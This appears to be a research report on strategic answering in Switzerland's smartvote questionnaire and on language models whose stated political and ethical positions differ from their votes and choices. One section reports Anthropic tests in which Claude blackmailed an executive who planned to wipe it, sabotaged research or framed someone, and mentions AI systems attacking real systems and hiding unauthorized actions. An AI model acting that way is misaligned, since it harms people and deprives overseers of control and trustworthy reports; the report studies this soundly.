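Candidates answer smartvote's questions during a campaign, and the site's recommendations can win them votes, so they have a reason to choose answers that please voters, whatever they believe. In one Swiss survey, more than half of the candidates had followed their party's guidelines on at least some questions. Simulations show that a well-chosen set of answers can double a candidate's visibility on the site, but nobody has measured how many candidates choose their answers this way.

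Candidates can gain a lot by answering strategically. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner et al., 2025) reports 2.1 million smartvote recommendations in 2023 and cites an earlier survey in which 67 percent of users said the site had influenced their vote.

Parties have an interest in the answers too. Fivaz and colleagues report that some Swiss parties give their candidates guidelines for the questionnaire. In a survey that Ladner and colleagues published in 2008, 10 percent of candidates followed such guidelines to a considerable extent, and another 45 percent followed them on a few specific questions. Dutch parties, which answer as organisations, have admitted to answering strategically.

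Following a guideline can be honest, since a candidate with no opinion on a technical question may be happy to adopt the party's. But the answer then records the party's position under the candidate's name, which matters for a model of that person. Etter, Herzen and colleagues, in *Mining Democracy* (2014), noticed that left-wing candidates gave unusually uniform answers in 2011 and suggested that guidelines might be part of the reason. If so, guidelines might also help explain why digital twins of left-wing politicians were the most accurate, though nobody has tested this. A language model that has already learned a party's programme can fill in a candidate's missing answers more easily if the candidate copied the others from the party.

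### Legislators' reports about themselves

The survey on guidelines relied on candidates' descriptions of their own conduct, and politicians can be unreliable about that. *Self-Selection and Misreporting in Legislative Surveys* (Bundi, Varone and colleagues, 2018) used a 2014 survey in which Swiss members of parliament reported how often they had formally requested an evaluation of a public policy in the previous four years. The researchers then searched 9,203 parliamentary motions, questions and other interventions for terms such as "effectiveness", and one of them read the 271 hits.

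Of the 97 members who gave a usable answer, 45 percent gave one that matched the record, 41 percent reported more requests than the search had found, and 13 percent reported fewer. A third claimed to have made several requests, but the record showed that only 13 percent had. Some of the excess may have an innocent explanation. A keyword search can miss a request worded differently, and the researchers counted only requests by individual members, so someone who had worked on a committee's request may have remembered it as their own.

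Members who thought highly of evaluations were more likely to overstate how many requests they had made, and those who thought little of them were more likely to understate the number. A favourable attitude therefore predicted how many requests members reported but did not significantly predict how many they had made. A model trained on the survey would learn a link between attitude and conduct that has little support in the record.

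The study tested reports of past conduct rather than policy positions, so its error rates don't apply to smartvote answers. But it does suggest caution about the survey on guidelines. If candidates dislike admitting that they took instructions, the true share is higher than 55 percent.

### How matching rewards mild answers

A candidate can become more visible without changing sides on any question. smartvote's current city-block method adds up the differences between answers. Until 2025, according to smartvote's *Voting recommendation*, the site used the Euclidean distance, which squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones.

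In an invented example, a candidate's honest answer to all three questions is Yes (100 points), but the candidate considers ticking Rather yes (75 points) each time. One voter answers Yes, Yes and No (0 points). The city-block distance between the voter's answers and the candidate's honest ones is 0 + 0 + 100 = 100 out of a possible 300, a match of 67 percent. The distance from the softened answers is 25 + 25 + 75 = 125, a match of 58 percent. A second voter gives the same answers as the first, except Rather yes to the first question.

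| Voter's answers | Method | Match with honest answers | Match with softened answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, No | City-block | 67% | 58% |
| Yes, Yes, No | Euclidean | 42% | 52% |
| Rather yes, Yes, No | City-block | 58% | 67% |
| Rather yes, Yes, No | Euclidean | 40% | 54% |

Under the city-block method, softening a Yes moves the candidate 25 points away from voters who ticked Yes and 25 points closer to all others. This reduces the average distance whenever fewer than half of the voters ticked Yes. The Euclidean method favours softening much more. The squared difference rises by 625 for a voter who ticked Yes but falls by 4,375, seven times as much, for one who ticked No.

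A small average distance doesn't guarantee a place at the top of anyone's list, because rivals may be closer. Berdoz and colleagues therefore tested the strategy on data from the 2023 election by softening all the answers of one party's candidates, leaving the other parties unchanged and recalculating the recommendations. A party's visibility is its share of the top places, counting as many places as the canton has seats in the National Council. The table gives the average change in visibility across parties, weighted by their votes, and the change when a party made all its answers firm instead.

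| Matching method | All answers mild | All answers firm |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (smartvote until 2025) | +207% | −71% |
| City-block (smartvote now) | +46% | −50% |
| Agreement count (Stemwijzer) | −36% | −4% |
| City-block with a bonus (smartvote until 2010) | −81% | +27% |

The best way to answer thus depends on the formula, which smartvote has changed twice. Schwarz and colleagues studied the votes of members who had answered in 2003 and 2007, when the method apparently penalized mild answers. The candidates who wrote the training comments of 2015 to 2023 answered under a method that rewarded mild answers. A candidate who answered "Rather yes" in 2019 may therefore have held a firmer view than one who gave the same answer in 2007, and the earlier finding that only two thirds of mild answers matched the later vote may not hold for newer data.

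There is no direct evidence that candidates adapted to the formula. Candidates with milder answers did appear in more recommendations in 2023, but this would also happen if they were sincerely moderate. A developer who worries that candidates softened their answers can merge Yes with Rather yes, as the digital-twin study did, but this also erases real differences in conviction. Berdoz and colleagues similarly suggest that the site itself let candidates answer only yes or no, while voters keep all four options.

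### Building the ideal candidate

Etter and colleagues asked how a candidate should answer the smartvote questionnaire to appear in as many recommendations as possible. They used the 2011 answers to its 32-question version to draw a map on which candidates with similar answers lie close together. Near the centre they found a spot with no candidates, although voters were spread more evenly. They worked out which answers would place a candidate there and rounded each to the nearest permitted option.

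This invented candidate appeared in the top 50 recommendations for more than 100,000 of about 230,000 voters, roughly twice as many as the most successful real candidate. The method needs no data on voters, only the rivals' answers, which were public. Choosing the median candidate's answer to every question worked less well.

The results are better still with data on voters. Berdoz and colleagues used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a set of answers and mostly keeps those that improve the result. In Zurich, their invented candidate appeared in the top 36 for 53 percent of voters, compared with 25 percent for the most visible real candidate. The figure was still 52 percent when they used answers from only 1 percent of the voters, about 1,000 people. A party could survey that many people before an election. Only two of the candidate's 75 answers were at either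 end of the scale.

Greater visibility may not win the invented candidate votes, because voters who read the profile may find the combination of answers odd. The site's users are also younger, more urban and more left-leaning than the electorate. Only about 10 percent of them named the SVP as their preferred party in 2023, when it won 28 percent of the vote. A candidate who tailored answers to these users would move away from the views of the wider public, and a model trained on those answers would learn them as the candidate's own opinions.

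### Parties that coordinate

Before the 2019 Finnish election, the few candidates of the small Feminist Party decided together how to answer the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat's questionnaire. *Designing Voting Advice Applications* (Isotalo, 2020) describes how this helped them. The newspaper's application recommended parties according to a user's distance from all of their candidates. Under this rule, a party whose candidates give nearly identical answers does well among voters near its position, because it has no outliers to lower its score. The application recommended the Feminist Party to many Green and Left Alliance candidates, and the newspaper changed the calculation during the campaign.

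Berdoz and colleagues found a similar advantage for Swiss lists whose candidates answer alike. In the recommendations of individual candidates, the advantage went instead to parties that fielded more candidates relative to their votes, which received a disproportionate share of the top places.

The people who run a voting advice application have even more influence than the parties. Choosing the 12 questions that suited the Greens best could have raised the party's visibility in the canton of St. Gallen by 120 percent. There is no sign that smartvote has done this. Its choice of questions also determines which topics a model trained on the answers learns about.

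To make coordination visible, Isotalo calculated how closely each pair of candidates matched in the public broadcaster Yle's 2019 application. A web page shows the candidates as points and links any two whose match is above a chosen threshold of at least 80 percent. Katju Aro, the leader of the Feminist Party, had an average match of about 90 percent with her party colleagues, and the party's unusual closeness becomes obvious as the threshold rises.

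The network can't show why candidates agree. Members of a small party with a narrow programme may give the same answers sincerely, and in the Finnish case the coordination was already known from press reports. The network would also miss a party that told its candidates to give different answers. Still, the check is easy to run, and developers could use it on training data, where fifty copies of one party guideline would otherwise count as fifty independent opinions. Isotalo notes that no data exist on how common strategic answering is.

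### Who is missing from the data

Smartvote requires candidates to answer every question, even when they have no view, so the data probably contain some answers that mean little. Other applications let candidates skip questions and need a rule for scoring the skipped ones. One option is to treat a skipped question as complete disagreement with the voter, which also pushes candidates to answer when they have no view.

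What smartvote lacks is whole candidates, about 15 percent of them in 2023 and nearly 18 percent in 2011. Berdoz and colleagues give each party's 2023 vote share twice, once for all votes and once only for votes that went to candidates with a smartvote profile. The difference indicates whose candidates stayed away:

| Party | Share of all votes | Share of votes for smartvote participants |
|---|---|---|
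| SVP | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| Social Democrats | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| Party of Labour | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Lega dei Ticinesi | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The large parties are well covered, with a slight tilt to the left. The Lega, a right-wing party in Italian-speaking Ticino, is barely covered, since more than half of its votes must have gone to candidates without a profile. Stammbach and colleagues' training data also contains so few Italian comments that a model asked in Italian for the Lega's view has very little relevant data to draw on. It would probably still produce a fluent answer by combining material from other parties and regions.

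Training on comments leaves out more people, because comments are optional. Participants gave about 670,000 answers in 2019 and 2023 alone, while Stammbach and colleagues had about 100,000 usable comments from three elections, so more than five in six answers have no comment in their data. Candidates presumably write more when they care about a topic or want to qualify their answer, so a model trained on comments would overrepresent both committed and hesitant candidates.

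A skewed group of respondents doesn't always distort the result. Fewer than half of members of parliament took part in the survey that Bundi and colleagues analysed, with too few from the SVP and too many Social Democrats. Yet those who declined had requested evaluations about as often as those who took part. Researchers could check this because parliament's records cover every member, but no such record exists for losing candidates who never filled in smartvote.

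### Strategic answers that candidates later honour

A strategic answer can still match the candidate's later vote and raise the congruence rate. Suppose a candidate privately favours nuclear power but opposes it in the questionnaire because most voters in the canton do. Once elected, the candidate votes against new plants to avoid breaking a promise. Such cases may be common, because voting advice applications encourage people to treat answers as promises. The Oxford Internet Institute describes the questions as showing voters how candidates will vote once elected.

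A congruence rate of 85 percent could mean that every answer was sincere and that members later changed position in 15 percent of cases. It could also mean that 30 percent of the answers were strategic, and that members voted against half of those and in line with all the sincere ones. Comparing answers with votes can't distinguish between these possibilities. Party guidelines add to the problem, because a member who copies the party's answer and then votes with the party also produces a match.

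Etter and colleagues developed a different test. For each of 2,494 votes in the National Council between 2011 and 2013, they trained a simple statistical model to predict members' votes from their smartvote answers, then looked for members who voted against the prediction. On the 1,000 most predictable votes, the median member did so only 0.3 percent of the time. But this test has its own blind spot, because the models were trained on the actual votes. If a whole party declares one thing and votes for another, the models will predict those votes from the party's answers, and the test will flag nobody.

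Fivaz and colleagues argue that strategic answers are a problem for representation only if politicians later depart from them. That is reasonable from the point of view of voters, who otherwise get the vote they were promised. But a strategic answer can still mislead a model that has to predict a candidate's position on something the questionnaire didn't cover. If a candidate strategically answers No to new nuclear plants, the model might predict that the candidate would also oppose money for reactor research. The candidate made no promise about research, though, and may vote on it according to their private view.

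### If candidates know that their answers train models

No study appears to have tested how candidates would answer if they knew that widely used models learn from their answers, so any prediction is speculative. Their audience would grow from the users of one website before an election to anyone who asks a chatbot about politics at any time. Strategic answers would therefore be more valuable, but different strategies would work. A distance formula favors mild answers, but training on comments doesn't use one. The method that Stammbach and colleagues used rewards a model for telling parties apart, so a party would gain more if many of its candidates repeated the same distinctive phrases.

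A party could easily repeat the same points many times in the data by writing template comments for all 75 questions and fielding many candidates to post them. Most of these candidates would never sit in parliament, so they would never have to vote on anything. A developer could remove exact copies, but the candidates could have a chatbot reword the comments.

Some candidates might become more careful instead, since a chatbot that can quote their old answers makes contradictions easier to catch. Others might stop writing comments or not take part at all. If cautious candidates drop out and strategic ones remain, the data would cover fewer candidates and the remaining answers would be less sincere.

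The existing comments are probably free of this effect, because candidates wrote them before Stammbach and colleagues published their model in 2024. Candidates in the 2027 Swiss election could know about the model. Many of them will also have answered in 2023, so researchers could look for sudden changes in how the same people answer and how much they write.

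## Language models that answer one way and vote another

A model trained on candidates' answers might decide differently from how it answers, even if every candidate answered sincerely and later voted accordingly. On the smartvote questionnaire, leading models of early 2026 agreed most with left-wing parties, but most of them sided with centrist parties when they voted on real Swiss referendums. Researchers who test more general values also find mismatches between what models declare and what they choose, although the size of the mismatch depends heavily on how the researchers ask.

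### Sixty-six questionnaires and forty-eight referendums

Joel Barmettler compared the two kinds of answers in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. For the stated positions, 66 models answered smartvote's 2023 questions in German. Each prompt gave the question, some background and arguments on both sides, and the model had to reply only with one of four options. Barmettler dropped eight budget questions and compared each model's answers to the other 67 with those of 184 elected members of the National Council. Nobody had trained or instructed the models to speak for a party.

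All 66 models ended up close together, to the left of the parliament's average. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably, and neither did open and closed ones. In general, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats (SP) and the Greens and least with the SVP, though more than half broke this pattern somewhere, usually by agreeing most with the Green Liberals.

For the enacted positions, nine leading models, each from a different company, voted on 48 Swiss federal referendums held from March 2021 to March 2026. In the main test, the models read the short German summary from the official booklet that voters receive before each vote, and had to answer Ja or Nein. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, so Barmettler compared the other eight models' votes with the parties' official voting recommendations.

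The two tests measure agreement differently. On the questionnaire, where answers run from 0 for No to 100 for Yes, the score is

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − member's answer)² ÷ 100²)

On the referendums, it is simply the percentage of proposals on which the model voted as the party recommended. To see which way a model leans, Barmettler arranged the six parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between a party's place in that order and the model's agreement with it. At −1, agreement falls with every step to the right, and at +1 it rises with every step. An invented model shows how the figure can change sign:

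| | SP | Greens | Green Liberals | The Centre | FDP | SVP | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 80 | 78 | 79 | 70 | 62 | 50 | −0.94 |
| Referendums | 45 | 47 | 65 | 85 | 80 | 55 | +0.60 |

The eight real models' correlations averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. A Wilcoxon test comparing each model's two correlations gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight models, which means that all eight shifted in the same direction.

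Five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre on the referendums, which is better evidence of centrist voting than the correlations are. None of the eight referendum correlations was significant by itself, and a correlation can't show that agreement peaks in the middle. The models agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the SP on the referendums, although they had agreed with the SP 4 points more than with The Centre on the questionnaire.

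Barmettler also found that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referendums (rank correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant. There was also little variation to predict from, since leading models from different families agreed with one another on the questionnaire more than politicians of the same party did.

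Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large rejected most proposals, whatever their political aim. Grok accepted 3 of the 48 and Mistral accepted 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 percent respectively. This looks more like a general tendency to reject change than a political leaning, although 23 progressive and 17 conservative proposals may be too few to reveal a modest leaning. The questionnaire results gave no sign of this behaviour, since both models were in the same centre-left cluster as the rest.

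For some models, the vote also depended on the language of the booklet. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 percent of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65 percent of the proposals in German and on 94 percent in Italian. These differences did not match the real divide between German-speaking and French-speaking voters. A developer who tests such a model only in German learns little about how it would vote for an Italian-speaking user.

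### Why the models moved to the centre

Barmettler thinks the most promising explanation is that referendums involve concrete trade-offs. A bill has drawbacks and side effects that a general question leaves out. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than others, so a model that rejects more proposals when their drawbacks are included will move away from the left without becoming more right-wing. Grok and Mistral fit this explanation well. The other six models fit it less well, because they shifted too but still voted yes on 45 to 65 percent of the proposals in German.

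The contrast between abstract questions and concrete bills is also weaker than it sounds. One smartvote question is about a specific policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, which the short referendum summaries left out. With longer versions of the booklet that included both sides' arguments, most of the models' votes stayed the same. The exception was Grok, whose share of yes votes rose from 6 to 25 percent.

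A simpler possibility is that the two tests cover different subjects. Schwarz and colleagues paired each parliamentary vote with a question on the same matter, but Barmettler did not match the 48 referendums to the 67 questions. Swiss citizens mostly vote on laws that parliament has passed and on popular initiatives that its majority rejects. The centre parties usually belong to that majority in both cases, so a model that merely sided with the authorities would look centrist. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the government's recommendation on 89.1 percent of the proposals and with The Centre's on 88.4 percent. Barmettler attributes this to centrism rather than deference to the government, but the two figures are so close that they fit either explanation.

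The answer scales differed as well, with four options on the questionnaire and two on the ballot. Merging four options into two could reverse the direction of agreement, although Barmettler argues that it would only lower agreement. Suppose that on ten questions a model differs from the SP three times, each time between Rather yes and Rather no, and from The Centre twice, each time between Yes and No. Its agreement is 92.5 percent with the SP and 80 percent with The Centre. If only yes and no count, the figures become 70 and 80 percent, which puts The Centre ahead. Merging seems unlikely to have produced the whole shift in all eight models, but recalculating the questionnaire results with merged answers would show whether it did.

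Memory may be a bigger problem. The models' training data probably contained news about many of these referendums, including the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 close ones, in which the winners got at most 55 percent. A second model also voted with the winning side in 12 of those 13, while the other six models did so in between five and nine. Judging a bill on its merits would hardly predict such close outcomes, so these two models were probably recalling at least some of them.

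Barmettler tested whether models were remembering referendum results by comparing votes held before and after a model's release. Cohere's Command A matched 80 percent of the earlier results and 75 percent of the later ones, while Llama matched 75 percent and 62.5 percent. Neither drop is significant, but each model had only eight later votes, and neither is one of the two models with suspiciously good results. Barmettler adds that remembering a result doesn't determine whose recommendation a model's vote will match. However, the centre parties are on the winning side in most Swiss referendums, so a model that voted with remembered results would tend to agree with them. Memory can't fully explain the agreement, since DeepSeek voted with the winning side only 70 percent of the time but with The Centre 88 percent of the time.

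The popular vote on nuclear plants on 28 February 2027 offers a cleaner test. Models released before then can't have been trained on the result, and smartvote's 2023 questionnaire covered the same subject, so researchers could compare a model's answer with its vote.

Even then, a model's vote would be a weaker kind of act than a politician's, because it has no consequences, nobody holds the model to it, and its form is still that of an answer to a question. The experiment shows that models' positions depend on how researchers ask for them, but not whether a model with real authority would follow its questionnaire answers or its referendum votes.

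### Declared values and choices in everyday situations

Similar mismatches appear outside politics. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested models on 56 general values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. Each model first stated whether it agreed with a value in a given setting. In a separate task, it chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The study averaged results over eight wordings of each task.

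The choice contradicted the statement in 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 pairs, depending on the model. Swiss members of parliament contradicted their answers about as often, but the comparison makes the models look more consistent than they are, because the models agreed with roughly three quarters of the values. A model that picked the agreeing action at random three quarters of the time would still match its statements in about 63 percent of the pairs. The study's main score, F1, focuses on the rarer disagreements. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and random answers would score about 0.3.

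Almost all of GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches were cases where it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's were mostly cases where it endorsed a value and then chose against it.

Some of these mismatches may result more from the test than from the models. One model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose an action in which a team leader delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, though a person could dislike dominance and still run a team that way. A language model had generated the actions, and people from the relevant countries who checked 90 of them judged 88 percent correct. If the other actions have a similar error rate, faulty actions could account for a good part of the 14 to 19 percent mismatch rate. The Dutch researchers faced the same difficulty when they matched questionnaire statements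 with loosely related motions.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured how far a model moves away from a principle when the question becomes specific. They asked 23 general questions in ten wordings each and then put the same principle into concrete scenarios. Their simplest measure is

D = | Pr(principle | context) − Pr(principle) |

where the second term is how often the model endorses the principle in general and the first is how often it follows the principle in the scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in nine wordings out of ten and follows it in half of the scenarios, D is 0.4. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With so few answers per principle, chance alone would push D somewhat above zero. The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave a neutral reply to 84 percent of the general questions.

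One example is a real inconsistency. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it steered a driverless car into one person to save five pedestrians. But when the car would hit two people instead of one, the model refused to swerve, even though swerving would still have saved a net three lives. Other examples are less convincing. The model agreed that people generally value looks over money in a partner, and then, in the role of a woman called Kate, chose the man with the higher income. These answers don't conflict, because one character's choice can differ from how people generally behave.

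The Kate example is more useful for showing that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its choice. When the model played Peter, a man with the same looks and income as Kate, it chose the more attractive partner. Only gender had changed, but when Gu and colleagues asked the model to explain Kate's choice, its answer cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. A model's explanations may therefore not reliably predict how it will vote.

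### How the answer options change the gap

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that the size of the gap between models' stated and enacted values depended on whether the models could decline to choose. They had 24 models rank 16 values in two ways. For the stated ranking, each model compared the values in pairs. For the enacted ranking, it made choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and a value moved up whenever the model chose the action that expressed it. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

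When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation varied widely between models. It rose markedly when they could answer "Equal preference" or "Depends" to the general comparisons, because the researchers then built the stated ranking only from comparisons where the model took a side. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models then hardly ever took a side, which left little to compare.

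This resembles the Swiss finding that firm answers predict votes much better than mild ones. In both cases, a forced choice makes a weak preference look like a clear position, which causes some of the later contradictions. A single figure for the gap between a model's words and choices therefore means little without the answer options. In the version that gave the highest correlations, more capable models tended to be more consistent. That is mildly encouraging, since most of these studies used models less capable than newer ones.

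People don't do much better on such tests. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 55 people, using 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices expressed was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. But the models made almost identical choices, while the people's choices varied widely. If models that represent different parties inherit this uniformity, they could declare different positions and still make similar choices.

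There is little good evidence that models act more consistently when they reason first or are reminded of their values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found in 4,941 scenarios that the gap persisted when models reasoned explicitly, and that checking and rewriting the finished text helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of sixteen values into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This made a few models more consistent but many less so, including all the Claude models. Earlier work had found that such reminders helped noticeably with three values and only slightly with six, so sixteen may be too many to weigh at once, and a questionnaire with 75 answers would be harder still.

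### Whether training on statements changes decisions

Training changes a model more deeply than instructions do. The best evidence that training on statements can change decisions comes from research on ethics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, to stop the model from behaving badly as an agent, using tools such as a company's email on its own. In one fictional test, the model is given information that an executive is about to have it wiped and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

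Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data:

| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
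| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the closest to training on statements. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model explains what it would recommend. It never uses a tool or makes the decision itself. Yet this training changed the model's own choices as much as training on scenarios like the test did, with 1/28 of the text. It also improved the model's results on a broader assessment of misbehaviour more than training on those scenarios did.

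In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 percent, hardly better than with no further training. The improvement therefore came from careful replies that explained the principles, and very little of it came from advice as such. Candidates' comments might similarly carry over to decisions better than their ticked answers, because the comments give reasons. But many comments are a single terse sentence, and few discuss what to do when a principle conflicts with the party or with a compromise.

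The same research also contains evidence that training does not transfer easily. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat conversations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for models used mainly for chat but not for agents, and that this is largely why the blackmail occurred. So good answers in conversation did not, by themselves, produce good decisions. Even after training on documents about the constitution, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

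Later experience at Anthropic supports this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so its written explanations are a less complete guide to its decisions.

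These findings are compatible. Training on statements can change decisions, but how much depends on what the statements say and what the model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had described. The same could happen with a party's questionnaire answers. If one model took a no to nuclear power as a view about cost and another took it as a view about safety, they would vote differently on a cheap new type of reactor.

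Ethical training also has an advantage over political training. Blackmail is wrong by nearly any standard, and a general model has been trained on countless texts that condemn it, so ethical training strengthens what the model has already learned. A model that has to vote as the SVP or the SP must keep apart several sets of views that contradict one another, and most of them also contradict its default views. Huang and colleagues found that models did up to 6.6 percent worse when acting as someone who holds a value than when only selecting the option that expresses it.

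Neither of the two Swiss projects that trained models on smartvote data compared the models' output with later votes, and Barmettler tested voting only with general models. With fairly few resources, researchers could combine the two approaches by training a model on a party's 2023 comments, having it vote on bills that came before parliament afterwards, and comparing its votes with the party line. They would also need to test the same model without the political training, because if models drift to the centre whenever they vote, a model could match a party that often compromises without having learned anything about that party.

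## Training on votes and other behaviour instead of statements

Candidates' answers don't always match their votes, so developers could train models on the votes instead. Parliaments record far more votes than any questionnaire has questions, and a language model given politicians' party and past votes has predicted their new votes with about 92 percent accuracy. But a voting record doesn't include the reasons for a vote, which may be tactical. Only about one in 25 of the Swiss candidates who fill in the smartvote questionnaire wins a seat in the National Council, so most have no voting record there. Research on social media also shows that people's behaviour can be a worse guide to what they want than their statements.

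### Matching voters to recorded votes

Some voting advice tools already use votes. EuroMPmatch asks users how they would have voted in 20 key votes of the 2019–2024 European Parliament and how important each topic is to them. It then shows which members, European party groups and national parties voted most like them. EUmatrix's *EuroMPmatch* lists its developers as Doru Frantescu, who heads EUmatrix, and the political scientist Simon Hix. They had built similar tools for the 2014 and 2019 elections.

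Swissinfo's *Swiss government in-line with Swiss population, study shows* describes the Swiss Parlameter, a tool from the Institute for Swiss Economic Policy at the University of Lucerne. Users vote on the proposals from 18 federal referendums held over two parliamentary terms and see how their choices compare with those of members of parliament and parties.

Politicians can't change their past votes to suit a vote-based tool, although its makers still choose which votes to include. Such a tool covers only the past, whereas EUROMAT, a questionnaire tool for the 2024 European election, offered 20 statements on issues that could come before the next parliament, according to FIIA's *European Parliament elections 2024* (2024). Newcomers can answer a questionnaire but have no votes to compare. The Parlameter's project manager, Marco Portmann, sees it as an addition to smartvote rather than a competitor.

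Both vote-based tools still rely on the user's stated positions, since users say how they would vote without having to negotiate or keep a party group together. A member who accepted a compromise may therefore seem further from the user than they really are. The Parlameter's data also allow a comparison of real decisions by parliament and by voters. The National Council agreed with the majority of voters 66.5 percent of the time and the Council of States 74.9 percent.

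### Language models as voters

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' votes for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions with the parties' votes. Chen and colleagues argue that this method covers politics better than questionnaires, which usually have 20 to 65 statements that experts selected. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing conservative ones. The models were mostly small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

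Governing parties tend to reject opposition motions whatever their content, so a model that approves of most reasonable-sounding motions would resemble the left-wing opposition. This may explain part of the Dutch result, but it can't explain all of it, because agreement was also very low with the far-right FvD, another opposition party.

A second experiment tested whether a motion's supposed author mattered. For each party x, the researchers calculated

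EBI(x) = 100 × (1/n) × Σ [R(x, i) − R(i)]

where R(i) is 1 if the model supports motion i with no party named and 0 if it doesn't, R(x, i) is the same when the prompt attributes the motion to party x, and n is the number of motions. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions without a party name and 52 of the same motions under a party's name, that party's score is −8. The clearest negative scores went to right-wing parties, especially with GPT-4o mini. This would be a problem for a model that is meant to speak for such a party, since the party's name alone could turn it against the party's own proposals.

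Newer models look more moderate on American bills. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote as members of Congress on 1,221 bills and answer 46 survey questions as voters. On the bills, most models fell between the two parties on the main left-right dimension, though they were liberal on civil rights. On the survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey.

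The comparison groups may explain part of this contrast. A position that looks moderate among members of Congress, who are far apart politically, may look clearly liberal among ordinary voters. The models also played different roles in the two tests. Still, the result resembles the shift that Barmettler found between models' smartvote answers and their referendum votes.

### Predicting how politicians vote

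Testing a model's own votes is different from asking it to vote as a particular politician would. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four models play each of 710 members in 47 important votes of 2024. In the main version, the prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. To inform the model about the proposal, it also included the speeches that the groups' representatives had made before the vote, without their names or parties.

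The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, reached a weighted F1 of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. Always predicting a vote in favour would score 0.666. Weighted F1 counts common choices more than rare ones, so it penalises a model less than macro-F1 does for missing abstentions. The Llama model almost never predicted an abstention, although abstentions made up about 6 percent of the votes. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't capture the dilemma of members whose national party and European group disagree.

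The national party was the most useful single detail. With a smaller Llama model, the member's name alone gave a score of 0.681, the name and national party gave 0.722, and all the details together gave only 0.728.

Past votes can help considerably. In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) gave GPT-4o mini profiles of 432 members of the US House of Representatives, each with 20 of the member's earlier votes. For every bill, the model considered the member's own judgment, constituents' wishes and party leaders' position. Simulated leaders voted first, and the other members saw those votes before choosing.

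| Profile given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full profile | 91.8% |
| Without information about the constituency | 90.9% |
| Without bills the member had sponsored | 83.6% |
| Without past votes | 83.4% |
| Without personal information, including party | 82.9% |

Accuracy was still 90.8 percent when numbers replaced the names of members and bills, so the model wasn't relying mainly on memorized information about them. Profiles with all the available votes produced less accurate predictions than those with 20, and the gap grew as the record got longer. A developer therefore can't put a politician's whole voting record into a prompt and expect better predictions, at least with models of that generation.

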